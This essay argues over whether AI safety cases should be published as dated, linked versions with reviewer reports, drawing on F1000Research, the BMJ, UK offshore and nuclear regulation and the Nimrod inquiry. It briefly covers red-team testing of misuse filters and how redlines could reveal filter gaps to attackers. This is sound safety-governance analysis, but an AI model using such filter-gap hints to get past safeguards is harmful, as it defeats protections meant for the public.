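# Versioned Review of AI Safety Cases: Would Dated, Linked Versions Make Revisions Auditable?

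## What a safety case is and what an audit of its revisions needs

A safety case is an organized argument, together with the evidence behind it, for why a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the method formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Since 2024 researchers and companies have tried to adapt it to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. An AI developer might use a safety case to decide whether to release a model, or to show a regulator that the decision was sound.

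Developers revise these arguments, and outsiders often cannot tell what changed, why, or whether a reviewer prompted the change. In medical publishing, F1000Research, an open research platform, and the BMJ, a British medical journal, address a similar problem by publishing the versions of an article together with the reviewer reports on them. Dated, linked versions of safety cases might give outsiders the same kind of audit trail, a record from which they can reconstruct what a developer claimed, when and why the claim changed, and who prompted the change.

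### A small safety case taken apart

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) names four components of a safety case. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a yearly probability of disaster below some number. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the system and which safety measures are running. Readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. A folder of good test results is therefore not a safety case, because nobody has explained why those results are enough.

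For example, a company might offer a chat assistant to the public and want to show that the assistant gives little help to would-be hackers. The figures in this example are invented.

- Top claim: public access to the assistant adds very little risk of serious cyberattacks by people without training.
  - Sub-claim A: the assistant cannot guide an untrained person through an attack on a well-defended network.
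    - Evidence: in a capability test of 40 practice break-ins, the assistant solved 3. The company had set its limit at 8.
  - Sub-claim B: a filter blocks requests for help with simpler attacks, which the assistant could otherwise give.
    - Evidence: hired testers tried 200 times to get such help past the filter and succeeded 4 times.
- Assumptions: these two kinds of attack cover the risk; the practice tasks resemble real attacks; the model in service is the model the company tested; the filter runs on every product that contains the model.

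Sub-claim A is an inability argument, and sub-claim B rests on a tested safeguard. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, treats these as two types of safety case against misuse.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) also names the steps between claims. Splitting attacks into hard and simple ones is a decomposition, which works only if the two kinds together cover the risk. Replacing a claim about real networks with a claim about practice tasks is a substitution, which works only if the tasks are representative. The template attaches each such assumption to its argument as a "side-claim", where a critic can find it. It also lists "defeaters", specific ways the argument could fail.

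The assumptions about the model in service and the filter differ from the others because they can be true on the day of publication and false a week later. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), a much fuller example, makes it a main claim that the safeguards will stay in place and keep working for as long as the deployment lasts. Its hypothetical developer keeps paying people to attack the safeguards after release, and corrects the deployment within about a month if the estimated risk climbs toward the limit. Such a safety case covers the deployed system, which includes the model weights in service and the instructions, filters, tools and monitoring around them. A company can change any of these without revising the document.

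### What developers publish

Few developers publish anything under the name "safety case". They publish three other kinds of document, each of which does part of the job.

A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks. It covers all the developer's frontier models, whereas a safety case covers one system. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, counted twelve developers with a published framework, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. OpenAI (2026) has since added a second framework, which sets out how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. Buhl and colleagues point out that to make a safety case from compliance with a framework, the developer would also have to justify the framework by explaining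 why a system that satisfies it is safe enough.

A developer publishes a system card alongside a model to report the model's tests, safeguards and known faults. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a recent example. Google's equivalent is a model card, and Google DeepMind also published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro under its safety framework. System cards contain much of the evidence that a safety case would need, but a developer can report results in one without tying them to a single top-level claim.

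Risk reports come closest. Under its safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Each report describes the models and safeguards as of a coverage date, and Anthropic publishes it within 30 days of that date. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August sets out its argument about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) as eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. This is plainly the form of a safety case, but the content differs somewhat. One risk report covers many models, and Anthropic uses it to estimate how large the risks are and whether the benefits justify them, which is a looser objective than staying under a fixed limit. Anthropic also redacts some passages from the public text but keeps them in the private version.

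Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level", the point at which it could pose severe risk without safeguards. An internal governance body reviews the safety case and any material update to it, but the framework includes no commitment to publish either. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, OpenAI described safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and said it was still working on a framework for them. For now, outsiders who want to follow how these arguments change have to rely mainly on risk reports and system cards.

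### Why the text changes

Buhl and colleagues favor an explicit argument partly because it lets people see how the conclusion is affected when a piece of evidence changes or a safeguard stops working. Safety cases are meant to be revised, and Goemans and colleagues append a revision protocol to their template. But developers revise for at least six different reasons, and recent documents include examples of each.

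On September 22, 2026, OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, after finding that it had misconfigured the earlier runs. New evidence can change the support for a conclusion without changing the conclusion. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it found the evidence in Anthropic's risk report inadequate to establish this and relied partly on evidence that had appeared after the model's release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) warns that such cards may be updated if the model changes.

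Safeguards also change or turn out to have gaps. Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report that over eleven months it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors without its bioweapon filters, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The standard can change too. In May 2026, between its February and August risk reports, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A reviewer may also object. Anthropic (2025) sent a draft of its pilot risk report to METR and an internal review team, then edited it partly in response to their reviews.

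The reason for a revision matters. Suppose the company's website changes its rating of the added risk of cyberattacks from "very low" to "low". Any of six histories could explain the change.

| Reason for the revision | What happened | What follows for the earlier text |
|---|---|---|
| Error found | The scoring script had counted three solved tasks as failures | It was wrong from the start |
| New evidence | Testers gave the same model more time, and it solved 6 tasks | It was reasonable when written, but the risk was already higher |
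| Changed model | The company put a retrained model into service | It still holds for the old model |
| Changed safeguard | The company turned the filter off for one group of customers | It held until that day |
| Changed standard | The company redefined "very low" | The risk has not moved |
| Reviewer's objection | A reviewer argued that 40 tasks were too few to support "very low" | It was overconfident, though no fact about the assistant has changed |

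Someone who sees only the latest version reads "low" in every row and can't tell that it ever said "very low". A saved copy of the old page would show the change but not the reason for it. Readers need the reason to decide what to do next. A business customer that adopted the assistant in the spring has reason to review months of use if the script was faulty, but not if the company only redefined a word. A revision can also have more than one reason, as when a reviewer's objection leads to a new test that exposes an old error.

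A revision can be harder to see when the conclusion stays the same. If a retrained model solves 10 of the 40 tasks and the company raises its limit from 8 to 12, sub-claim A still holds and the website need not change. An auditor would probably most want to catch this kind of revision.

### Seven questions for judging a revision

None of the standards cited so far includes a test for whether outsiders can audit a revision, so the comparison here uses its own test of seven questions.

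1. Does every version stay available? A version is one dated, fixed state of a document that people can cite separately from earlier and later states. If "low" overwrites "very low", there is nothing left to compare.
2. Does each version carry its own date? One date on the cover can mislead. The revised copy of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its Claude Mythos Preview model still has April 7 on the cover, and only the changelog inside gives April 10. A risk report needs its coverage date as well.
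3. Can a reader see the change? A changelog is the author's own list of changes, and an entry such as "clarified risk language" would fit all six rows of the table. A redline marks every insertion and deletion, so it leaves the author less room to choose what readers notice.
4. Does the developer give the reason? Even a perfect redline shows only that one word replaced another.
5. Does each reviewer report identify the version it judged? Otherwise praise for an early text can seem to cover a later one, and an objection can seem to concern a passage that is no longer there. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, and told readers that the original review was of the text as first received.
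6. Does the record identify the deployed system? "The assistant" is too vague when a company can replace the model or reconfigure the filter under the same product name. OpenAI cautions that its comparison scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones it tested at launch.
7. Would anyone notice an alteration or an omission? A developer that holds the only copy of the record can edit an old version or drop one. Numbered versions and a fixed publication schedule make a gap easier to spot, but an outsider still needs an independent copy, or some other means of checking, to detect a quiet edit.

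Some of these questions matter more than others. Without the old versions, an outsider can answer almost none of the rest, whereas if only the reason for a change is missing, they can still see the change and ask about it. A developer can keep, date and explain its versions alone, but it needs a reviewer's cooperation to link the reviews and someone else to hold the record so that tampering is visible. Redactions complicate the third question in particular, because a reviewer with the private text may see a change that the public redline omits.

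The test measures how well an argument is recorded, not how good the argument is, so a developer could pass on all seven counts with a safety case that is badly wrong. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors had already decided. A well-kept archive of such documents would still be paper safety, but it would give other people a chance to find the mistake and establish how long it stood.

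### Three positions

The first position is that developers should publish every version of a safety case, along with the reviewers' reports on it. The idea comes from medical publishing. Its closest counterpart in AI appears to be the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in which Anthropic commits to working toward "comprehensive, public external review" of its risk reports. Anthropic calls this effort an experiment.

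A second position is that inspectors with confidential access should get the full history and the public should get the inspectors' findings. Much of this approach comes from older industries such as nuclear power, where a regulator must approve a safety case before it grants a license. An early example in AI is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that included a public statement on redactions. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists statutory access to models and independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in British regulation. Both measures would help inspectors and are compatible with a public history.

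According to the third position, the record should follow the running model, because a history of documents becomes outdated whenever the deployed system changes. Published work on AI already makes the underlying argument. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a "through-life document", which developers maintain from early design until they retire the system, and they criticize much AI work for concentrating on the moment of deployment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that traditional safety cases rely on stable architectures and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack. Both works are about how to build and maintain the safety argument, so applying them to a revision record is an inference.

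## The case for publishing every version with its reviews

Medical publishing offers developers two models. F1000Research publishes an article first and then has it reviewed in public. The BMJ has articles reviewed in private and publishes the review history of those it accepts. Both give readers successive versions and signed reviews, but F1000Research's record covers revisions after publication, while the BMJ's covers those before it. A safety case probably needs both kinds of record.

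### How F1000Research handles an article

The procedure in F1000Research's *How It Works* has eight steps.

1. **Checks.** In-house staff check that the article is within scope, follows the ethics and data policies, and is clear enough for reviewers to assess. No editor decides whether to accept it.
2. **Publication.** The article goes online within a week of the authors finalizing it, under the label "Awaiting Peer Review".
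3. **Invitation.** Staff invite expert reviewers, who must not work at the authors' institution or collaborate closely with them. Authors may not contact reviewers, but they have a large say in who the reviewers are. Under F1000Research's *Open Access Peer Review*, they must suggest at least five before the article can appear.
4. **Verdict.** Each reviewer writes a signed report and chooses one of three verdicts. "Approved" means that the article needs minor changes at most. "Approved with Reservations" means that it has merit but needs specific, sometimes significant, revisions. "Not Approved" means that its flaws seriously undermine the findings. Staff check that the report meets a code of conduct and then publish it beside the article.
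5. **Reply.** Authors can answer each report in public. The journal encourages this but does not require it.
6. **New version.** Authors can publish as many new versions as they like. F1000's *Article versioning* requires a note of up to 300 words with each one, detailing all the revisions. A version that answers reviewers normally carries the label "Revised", and one that adds later developments carries the label "Update".
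7. **Second verdict.** Staff invite the original reviewers to judge the new version.
8. **Passing.** An article passes review with two Approved verdicts, or with one Approved and two Approved with Reservations. PubMed and other databases then index it, and F1000Research deposits all the versions and reports.

Every version of an article and every reviewer's report has its own DOI, a permanent identifier, so a critic can cite version 1 or a single hostile review. Old versions stay online with a notice that a newer one exists. Authors can't escape a bad review by withdrawing the article, at least under the *Publishing Terms & Definitions* of MNI Open Research, a sister platform that F1000Research runs for the Montreal Neurological Institute. A single bad review can't block an article, because an article with two approvals passes even if a third reviewer finds it fundamentally flawed.

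F1000Research also changed the usual form of citation. It puts the version number and the reviewers' verdicts so far in square brackets directly after the title, so that people who copy the title won't accidentally leave them out.

### One article, three versions

*maxRatio improves the detection of samples with abnormal amplification profiles* (Marongiu, Shain and colleagues, 2021) went through three versions in about a year. It compares two ways of reading a laboratory test that estimates how much HIV is in a patient's blood: the conventional "fit-point" method and maxRatio, which Shain had developed.

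| Date | Event | Citation string |
|---|---|---|
| August 24, 2020 | Authors publish version 1 | version 1; peer review: awaiting peer review |
| June 10, 2021 | Emiliano Panieri approves version 1 | version 1; peer review: 1 approved |
| June 29, 2021 | Authors publish version 2; Panieri approves it the same day | version 2; peer review: 1 approved |
| July 13, 2021 | Joel Tellinghuisen gives version 2 a Not Approved | version 2; peer review: 1 approved, 1 not approved |
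| September 14, 2021 | Tellinghuisen approves version 3, published on August 31; Panieri had approved it on September 1 | version 3; peer review: 2 approved |

The last string appears on the article's page. The earlier ones follow from the journal's citation rule and the dates of the reports.

Panieri, of Sapienza University of Rome, approved version 1 but asked for nine small changes. One was to describe the two methods' agreement on which samples were reactive (roughly, positive) as "noticeably robust" instead of "almost perfect". Version 3 uses Panieri's wording and gives the same kappa as before, 0.885, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The wording had probably changed by version 2, because Panieri wrote in reviewing that version that the authors had "properly addressed all my previous requests".

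A reader can check that statement and find it slightly generous. Panieri also asked for the article's closing sentence to be reworded, but version 3 keeps it exactly as the first report quoted it. A reader who knows some statistics might also question the advice about kappa. A common convention labels any value above 0.8 "almost perfect", and the authors had used that label until their reviewer got them to replace it with a vaguer one. Readers can therefore use the record to assess the reviewer's judgment as well as the authors'.

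Tellinghuisen, a chemist at Vanderbilt University, was more critical. He objected that the title was "not quite a truthful description" of the work, because the two methods had given nearly identical results. He also had trouble opening the data, and he pointed out that the paper wrongly gave 10 out of 22 samples as 43.4%. Six days later Marongiu and colleagues replied that maxRatio had helped with the few samples on which the methods disagreed, and that these samples were the point of the study. In version 3 they corrected the percentage to 45.5% and added a guide to the data files, but they kept the title. Tellinghuisen approved this version, accepted their explanations "with minor exceptions", and conceded that two of his own technical points had been wrong.

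The authors answered the dispute about the title with an argument, without changing the article, so someone with all three versions but no reviews would never learn of the dispute. With the reviews, readers can also see that Tellinghuisen calculated 41.6 where the article has 46.525 and asked about the formula in a final report, which has no reply beneath it. Neither reviewer mentioned that the article reports 2,544 reactions but lists three groups that add up to 2,533. This discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, which anyone can now ask for.

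A weakness of the citation string is that it can change while the text stays the same. Version 1 of *The academic, economic and societal impacts of Open Access* (Tennant, Waldner and colleagues, 2016) was at first awaiting review. A library's record of that version shows two approvals and one approval with reservations, while the journal's own file now shows four approvals and one approval with reservations. Anyone who cites a version's status therefore needs to add the date they checked it.

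Authors can also use versions to keep up with a changing subject. Version 2 of *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (2023), a "living" survey of ways to automate part of reviewing research, carries the "Update" label and displays the article's previous title. Elmore, McGuinness and colleagues (2025) have since published version 3. The survey is the closest parallel in the journal to a safety case for a changing model, although an outdated survey does much less damage than an outdated safety case.

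### What the BMJ does instead

The BMJ reviews papers before publishing them. *The peer review process*, which covers BMJ's journals in general, explains that an editor weighs the reviewers' opinions and then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for revisions. After publishing a research paper, the BMJ posts what it calls the prepublication history: all the earlier drafts, the signed reviews, the authors' replies, the report of the editorial meeting on the paper and, for clinical trials, the study protocol.

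The BMJ's own pages give two starting dates for publishing prepublication histories. Groves and Loder (2014), in *Prepublication histories and open peer review at The BMJ*, announced in September 2014 that the histories would appear "from this autumn". In its standing notice, as posted with *Speaking truth to power* (2021), the BMJ promises them for research papers published "from early 2015 onwards". The later date is safer to rely on. The BMJ's reviewers had already been signing their reviews for the authors to see for about 15 years, so the change was that the journal began publishing those reviews.

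The notice also includes the word "usually", and in rare cases the BMJ withholds part of a history, for instance to protect a reviewer who has a stigmatized illness, or for legal or regulatory reasons. It expects the authors not to release the withheld part. Most of the publisher's other journals do not publish reviews at all, according to BMJ's *Peer Review Terms and Conditions*.

Rejection leaves a much larger gap. The BMJ's *For Authors (test)*, an older draft of the journal's guidance, puts acceptance at about 4% of some 4,000 research articles a year, and reviewers agree to have their comments posted only if the paper is published. The public sees nothing for the other 96%. This caused trouble when the journal rejected a paper during a bitter dispute over junior doctors in Britain. Some people assumed that one reviewer, Professor Freemantle, was solely responsible for the rejection.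 The BMJ denied this in a blog post, but readers had no published file to check.

After publication, the BMJ takes readers' comments as "rapid responses", or letters to the editor posted online, and issues corrections when someone finds an error. One reader used a rapid response to criticize the design of a trial of publishing signed reviews. But the journal does not ordinarily publish second and third versions of a paper for the same reviewers to judge again.

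F1000Research shows the public every version from the first one it posts, including versions that fail peer review. The BMJ shows how an accepted paper reached its published form, after which the text changes little. A safety case changes both before and after publication. Anthropic edited its pilot risk report in response to reviews of a draft, and only the BMJ's practice would make that stage public. Later changes, prompted by retrained models and new tests, call for F1000Research's practice.

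### What linked versions would add to a safety case

Most directly, publishing every version would let outsiders see when a developer softens a claim. When the company in the opening example changes its rating from "very low" to "low", a reader with both versions can also check whether the underlying test results changed. In the HIV article, the adjective changed while the kappa stayed at 0.885, so the revision affected the wording but not the finding. The same comparison would show whether a company had retested its assistant or had only reworded its conclusion.

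Publishing every version with its reviews would let reviewers see whether the developer had answered their comments. A reviewer who comments on a draft now has to hope that the final text reflects the comments. If developers published each objection with the reply, the altered passage and a second verdict, reviewers would rarely need to explain which text they had judged, the way METR did with Anthropic's February report. A developer that was right to refuse a change could also point to a concession like Tellinghuisen's.

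Old versions would also let people score a developer's predictions. Safety cases contain forecasts, such as the claim in Clymer and colleagues' example that safeguards will keep working throughout the deployment. Suppose version 1 of the company's safety case gives a 5% chance that someone will find a reliable way past its filter within six months. After three months of worrying reports, version 2 raises this to 30%, and in the fifth month someone finds a way. A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

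- Version 1: (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90
- Version 2: (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49

The company was right to revise its estimate. But if version 2 had overwritten version 1, the company would look like a much better forecaster than it was when its first customers signed up. One miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance do happen. Several dozen forecasts, collected over a few years of reports, would show whether the company's probability estimates can be trusted. A developer could avoid this test by never giving a number. Reviewers could criticize the omission publicly, but they couldn't force the developer to give one.

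The last gain depends on incentives and is less certain. Today, a silent edit has no consequences for a developer unless somebody saved the old page. If readers are going to find the change anyway, they may assume the worst of the six possible reasons for an unexplained one, and a sentence of explanation takes little effort. This only works if somebody reads the record. Groves and Loder were similarly cautious about the BMJ's reform, which they expected to make reviewers and editors more accountable "at least to some extent". Studies of published reviews in medicine give some evidence on whether it did.

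### A minimal record for the small example

The record below, for the chat assistant from the opening section, fits on one page. Like the rest of the example, it is invented. The company publishes three versions of its safety case, and one outside reviewer judges each of them.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2 | May 11 | July 20 |
| Coverage date | February 27 | May 4 | July 13 |
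| Deployed system | Model 1, filter 1 | Model 1, filter 1 | Model 2, filter 1 |
| Rating of added risk | Very low | Low | Low |
| Practice break-ins solved, of 40 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Company's limit | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Attempts that beat the filter, of 200 | 4 | 4 (February test) | 4 (February test) |
| Label and reason | First version | Revised: reviewer's objection, new evidence | Update: changed model, changed standard |
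| Reviewer's verdict on sub-claim A | April 6: partly supported. Too few tasks, too little time for each | June 1: supported, though 40 tasks are still few | August 10: not supported. Why is the limit now 12? |
| Company's reply | Retested with more time | Will add tasks by the fall | None yet |

The reviewer's first objection is that the test could not quite rule out a true rate above the limit. The assistant solved 3 of 40 tasks, or 7.5%, and the limit is 8 tasks, or 20%. But if the tasks are a random sample of the attacks that matter, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.6% to 20.4%. The company responded by giving the model more time. The model then solved 6 tasks, and the rating went up to "low". A customer who wants to know why the rating changed can find out in about a minute.

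In Version 3, the hard case from the opening section, the model and the limit both change while the rating stays the same. These changes are easy to see in the record because results and limits have their own rows, which the company must fill in whether or not the conclusion changes. A less obvious problem, shown in the filter row, is that the only test of the filter dates from February, when the company was running a different model.

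Unlike F1000Research's reviewers, the record's reviewers judge single claims, because a safety case can be sound on one kind of attack and weak on another, and because many readers would take "Approved" on the cover to mean that the model was safe. For the same reason, the record has no rule for passing. Passing at F1000Research gets an article into some databases, but a company would be tempted to present two approvals from reviewers it had suggested as permission to release a model.

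Each new version should also come with a redline, since even an honest 300-word author's note leaves things out. If the company shows outside reviewers a draft before release, that draft becomes version 0, and the company publishes it with version 1, as the BMJ does with its drafts. Every citation should carry a date, to avoid the problem with the string on Tennant and colleagues' article. A citation could read "version 3; sub-claim A not supported, sub-claim B not reviewed; as of August 10".

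This is less work than it may seem. A developer that tests its models already has the numbers, and the reviewer has to write a report anyway. Most of the added work is keeping the same rows from one version to the next, which is also the requirement that would most hinder a developer with something to hide.

### Who would do the editor's job

AI developers have no equivalent of a journal editor to run this process. If a developer chose its own reviewers, sent them the text and posted their reports, it would be author, editor and publisher at once. It could pick friendly reviewers, show one reviewer a fuller text than the others, or hold back a hostile report until the next version had made it irrelevant.

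F1000Research weakens this objection because it has no editor in the usual sense either. Its staff check that reviewers meet the criteria, carry messages between them and the authors, make sure that reviewers cover every part of the article, and publish the reports. None of this requires them to decide whether the authors are right. So safety cases need a competent office that does not answer to the developer, but they could do without an editor who can judge the safety of a frontier model. Such a person would be hard to find, and agreeing on one would be harder still.

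Several bodies could provide one. A nonprofit evaluator such as METR knows the subject and already works with the large developers. But METR is one of the few organizations qualified to write the reviews, and it should not choose the reviewers for a case it reviews itself. A government institute would have more authority and perhaps a legal right to see the private text, but outsiders might doubt that it would publish criticism of a model its own government uses.

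A university or a group of developers could also own a platform for safety cases and hire an outside publisher to run it. MNI Open Research already has a similar arrangement. The Montreal Neurological Institute controls the platform, while F1000Research supplies the software and editorial services. *How versioning supports transparent research on Gates Open Research* (Nash, 2026) describes the same rules on versions and verdicts at Gates Open Research.

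The rules would need some changes. F1000Research publishes policies and guidelines as "documents", without peer review, so safety cases would need their own category. It also requires reviewers to have a formal appointment at a recognized institution and at least three articles as lead author, which would exclude some of the people best at breaking into AI systems. Letting authors suggest reviewers is also riskier in a field where few people are qualified and many of those have probably worked with the developers.

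Developers could pay the office a fee, just as authors on MNI Open Research already pay a charge for each article. If several developers paid, none of them could threaten to close the office by leaving. On balance, an independent office with evaluators like METR as reviewers looks like the best option.

The office's hardest duty would be getting reviews done on time. Version 1 of the HIV article received its first review after 290 days. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so with a delay that long, it would replace each report before anyone had reviewed it. The office would have to book reviewers in advance and set deadlines, which is feasible when the publication schedule is known. The BMJ's publisher gives its reviewers two weeks, though a safety case of several hundred pages would take longer.

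Such an office could not refuse to publish until a criticism had been dealt with, as The BMJ's editors can. F1000Research cannot do that either, but its authors still want to pass review. Version 2 of the HIV article had one approval and one Not Approved, which was not enough for inclusion in PubMed, so Marongiu and colleagues had a practical reason to satisfy Tellinghuisen. A developer whose model is already on sale has no comparable reason to satisfy a reviewer. Customers, insurers or regulators could provide one by relying only on claims that a reviewer has supported in the current version. Without such an incentive, the developer could leave criticisms unanswered, even if the office printed "none yet" in the row for replies.

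## The case for confidential inspection instead of a public history

Supporters of confidential inspection would let inspectors see everything, including the secret parts, and refuse a safety case that falls short. Their starting point is that a developer can ignore a hostile review but not a regulator that may order it to stop.

### Why an inspector might learn more than a reader

In the invented safety case for a chat assistant, testers got past the company's filter in 4 of 200 attempts. Whether that is good enough depends on what the four attempts were. The filter may well be adequate against untrained people if each attempt took an expert a week, but not if one of them was a sentence that anybody could copy. An inspector can read all four, but the company can't publish them without giving away instructions for beating its filter, so the public sees only the count.

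Publishing successive versions adds to the danger, because attackers can use the changes to find weaknesses. When a software company releases a security update, attackers compare the old code with the new to find the flaw it fixed, then attack customers who haven't installed it. They could use a redline of a safety case in the same way. If the company adds a paragraph about harmful requests disguised as homework, attackers learn that the filter used to miss them and that similar disguises may still work. The company therefore often has the most reason to redact the changes that an auditor most wants to see.

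Authors may also write more frankly if only inspectors will read a safety case. An engineer who expects reporters and plaintiffs' lawyers to read it has good reason to leave out a sentence like "we ran the filter test in a hurry", which would be useful to an inspector.

The evidence on frankness is mixed, however. GE Vernova, which sells nuclear reactors, admits in a published chapter of its British safety report on the BWRX-300 that there is a "gap" between how it treats some hazards, such as dropped loads, and what British assessors require. The assessors would have compared the two anyway, so hiding the gap would have gained the company little.

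Private safety cases can be evasive too. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a conference of nuclear engineers that military safety cases, which were not written for the public, tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted. Authors probably write defensively for anyone who can hurt them, and an inspector who can refuse a safety case can hurt them more than most readers can.

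The remaining argument is that a tidy public history can be mistaken for scrutiny. Haddon-Cave quoted a former railway inspector, Major Holden, who had told an earlier inquiry that safety audits "tended to chase paper trails" when they should have checked what was happening on the ground. Numbered versions with signed reviews and replies form a thorough paper trail, which a busy customer could easily take as proof that somebody had examined the assistant itself, when the reviewers had only read about it. An inspector with full access could question the assistant and check that the filter was running on every product.

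### How offshore operators revise a safety case

Britain's offshore oil and gas industry shows how inspection works when the inspector has real power. An operator must submit a safety case to the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), at least six months before starting up a production installation, and may not start until the HSE has accepted the case. After that, the operator must follow the procedures in the case that affect safety, and can be prosecuted if it doesn't.

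The rules for revisions depend on whether a change is "material". According to official guidance quoted in OEUK's *Guidance on whether a change constitutes a material change*, a material change is likely to be one that alters the basis on which the regulator accepted the original safety case. It can be a physical modification or a significant change in how managers run the installation. The law specifies a few cases. For example, moving a production installation to a new site is material, but work on a well is not, and operators notify the regulator of such work separately. Otherwise the operator has to decide. OEUK, the industry's trade body, acknowledges that this can be difficult, encourages operators to consult HSE, and rates example changes on a five-step scale from "Yes" to "No".

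If the change is material, the operator asks an independent verifier to comment on it. The operator then sends HSE the whole safety case with every proposed revision clearly marked, normally at least three months in advance. The revision has no effect until HSE accepts it. British law therefore already requires a redline, but the operator prepares it for the regulator, not the public.

HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains that the regulator assesses only the parts of the safety case that cover the material change. A series of individually acceptable changes could therefore add up to an installation that nobody has assessed as a whole. The operator must review the entire safety case at least every five years, which partly addresses this risk, and must send HSE a summary within 28 days of finishing. A material change does not restart the five-year period. HSE expects the review to be somewhat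 objective, for instance by including staff who neither run the installation nor maintain its safety case. HSE can also order an early review, most likely if it suspects that the safety case no longer matches the installation.

HSE can also order revisions, but it must explain why each one is necessary. If the operator's answer is unacceptable, HSE can suspend the safety case, and the installation must stop operating. Tellinghuisen, the critical reviewer of the HIV article, could only withhold approval.

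An AI regulator could copy most of this, but three months' notice would be a problem. Anthropic replaces its risk reports so often that a revision could be nearly out of date before it took effect. HSE may agree to a shorter period, and an AI regulator would have to do so routinely.

The offshore rules also deal with changes better than they preserve history. Operators must keep the safety case while it is current and audit reports for three years, but they need not keep superseded versions. HSE receives each marked-up copy, so an inspector can reconstruct the history only if HSE has filed those copies well.

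### What the public sees

People outside the industry generally have to request offshore documents, and the results vary. In the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruling *Health and Safety Executive (Decision Notice)* (2013), the requester had obtained various information about a safety case from HSE. Another requester wanted HSE's report on a blowout at the Elgin offshore wellhead, which had forced everyone on board to evacuate. HSE released a redacted version, and the commissioner upheld the redactions in ICO's *Health and Safety Executive* (2016).

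The Chemical Engineer's *UK safety regulator responds in full to fewer than a quarter* reports that HSE answered 24% of 470 freedom of information requests in full and withheld all the requested information for 40%. Of 39 government bodies, only one had a lower rate of full answers. These figures cover everything HSE regulates, so they don't show how often it refuses to release a safety case, but they suggest that an outsider would struggle to get every version of one.

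As early as 1995, a minister told Parliament that the law did not allow general public access to the full safety reports of hazardous industrial sites on land, although people could request the environmental information in them (Hansard, 1995). HSE's stated policy today, in its *General principles*, is to release information when this is necessary to counter an immediate risk to health and safety. That would cover information about an imminent fire on a platform, but would hardly cover an auditor's request to know why a rating changed two years ago.

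The nuclear industry is more open, at least about new designs. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) published its assessment of the UK HPR1000 reactor, in which an inspector examined the safety case's claims, arguments and evidence on hazards inside the plant. The assessment informed ONR's decision on whether to approve the design. For GE Vernova's reactor, the public can also read the company's own argument. According to ONR guidance, a site license requires the operator to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing its safety documents. But the published documents cover designs, and the audit problem is mostly about what happens to a safety case after the system is running.

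### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan just after mid-air refueling, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the official inquiry and published its findings as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The review concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refueling and ignited on a duct carrying very hot air. Engineers had introduced the underlying design flaws in stages between about 1969 and 1989.

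The Nimrod had a safety case, which was supposed to find such hazards. It took almost four years to produce, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser.

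Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reproduces the review's executive summary, which describes what happened to the fatal hazard, H73. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unresolved. The ministry's team failed to read BAE's reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable", on a basis the review called "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". QinetiQ signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

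The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. It blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption gave the people involved little reason to treat the safety case as more than paperwork. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base took no part in writing the safety case, and Haddon-Cave said in his speech that very few of them knew it existed.

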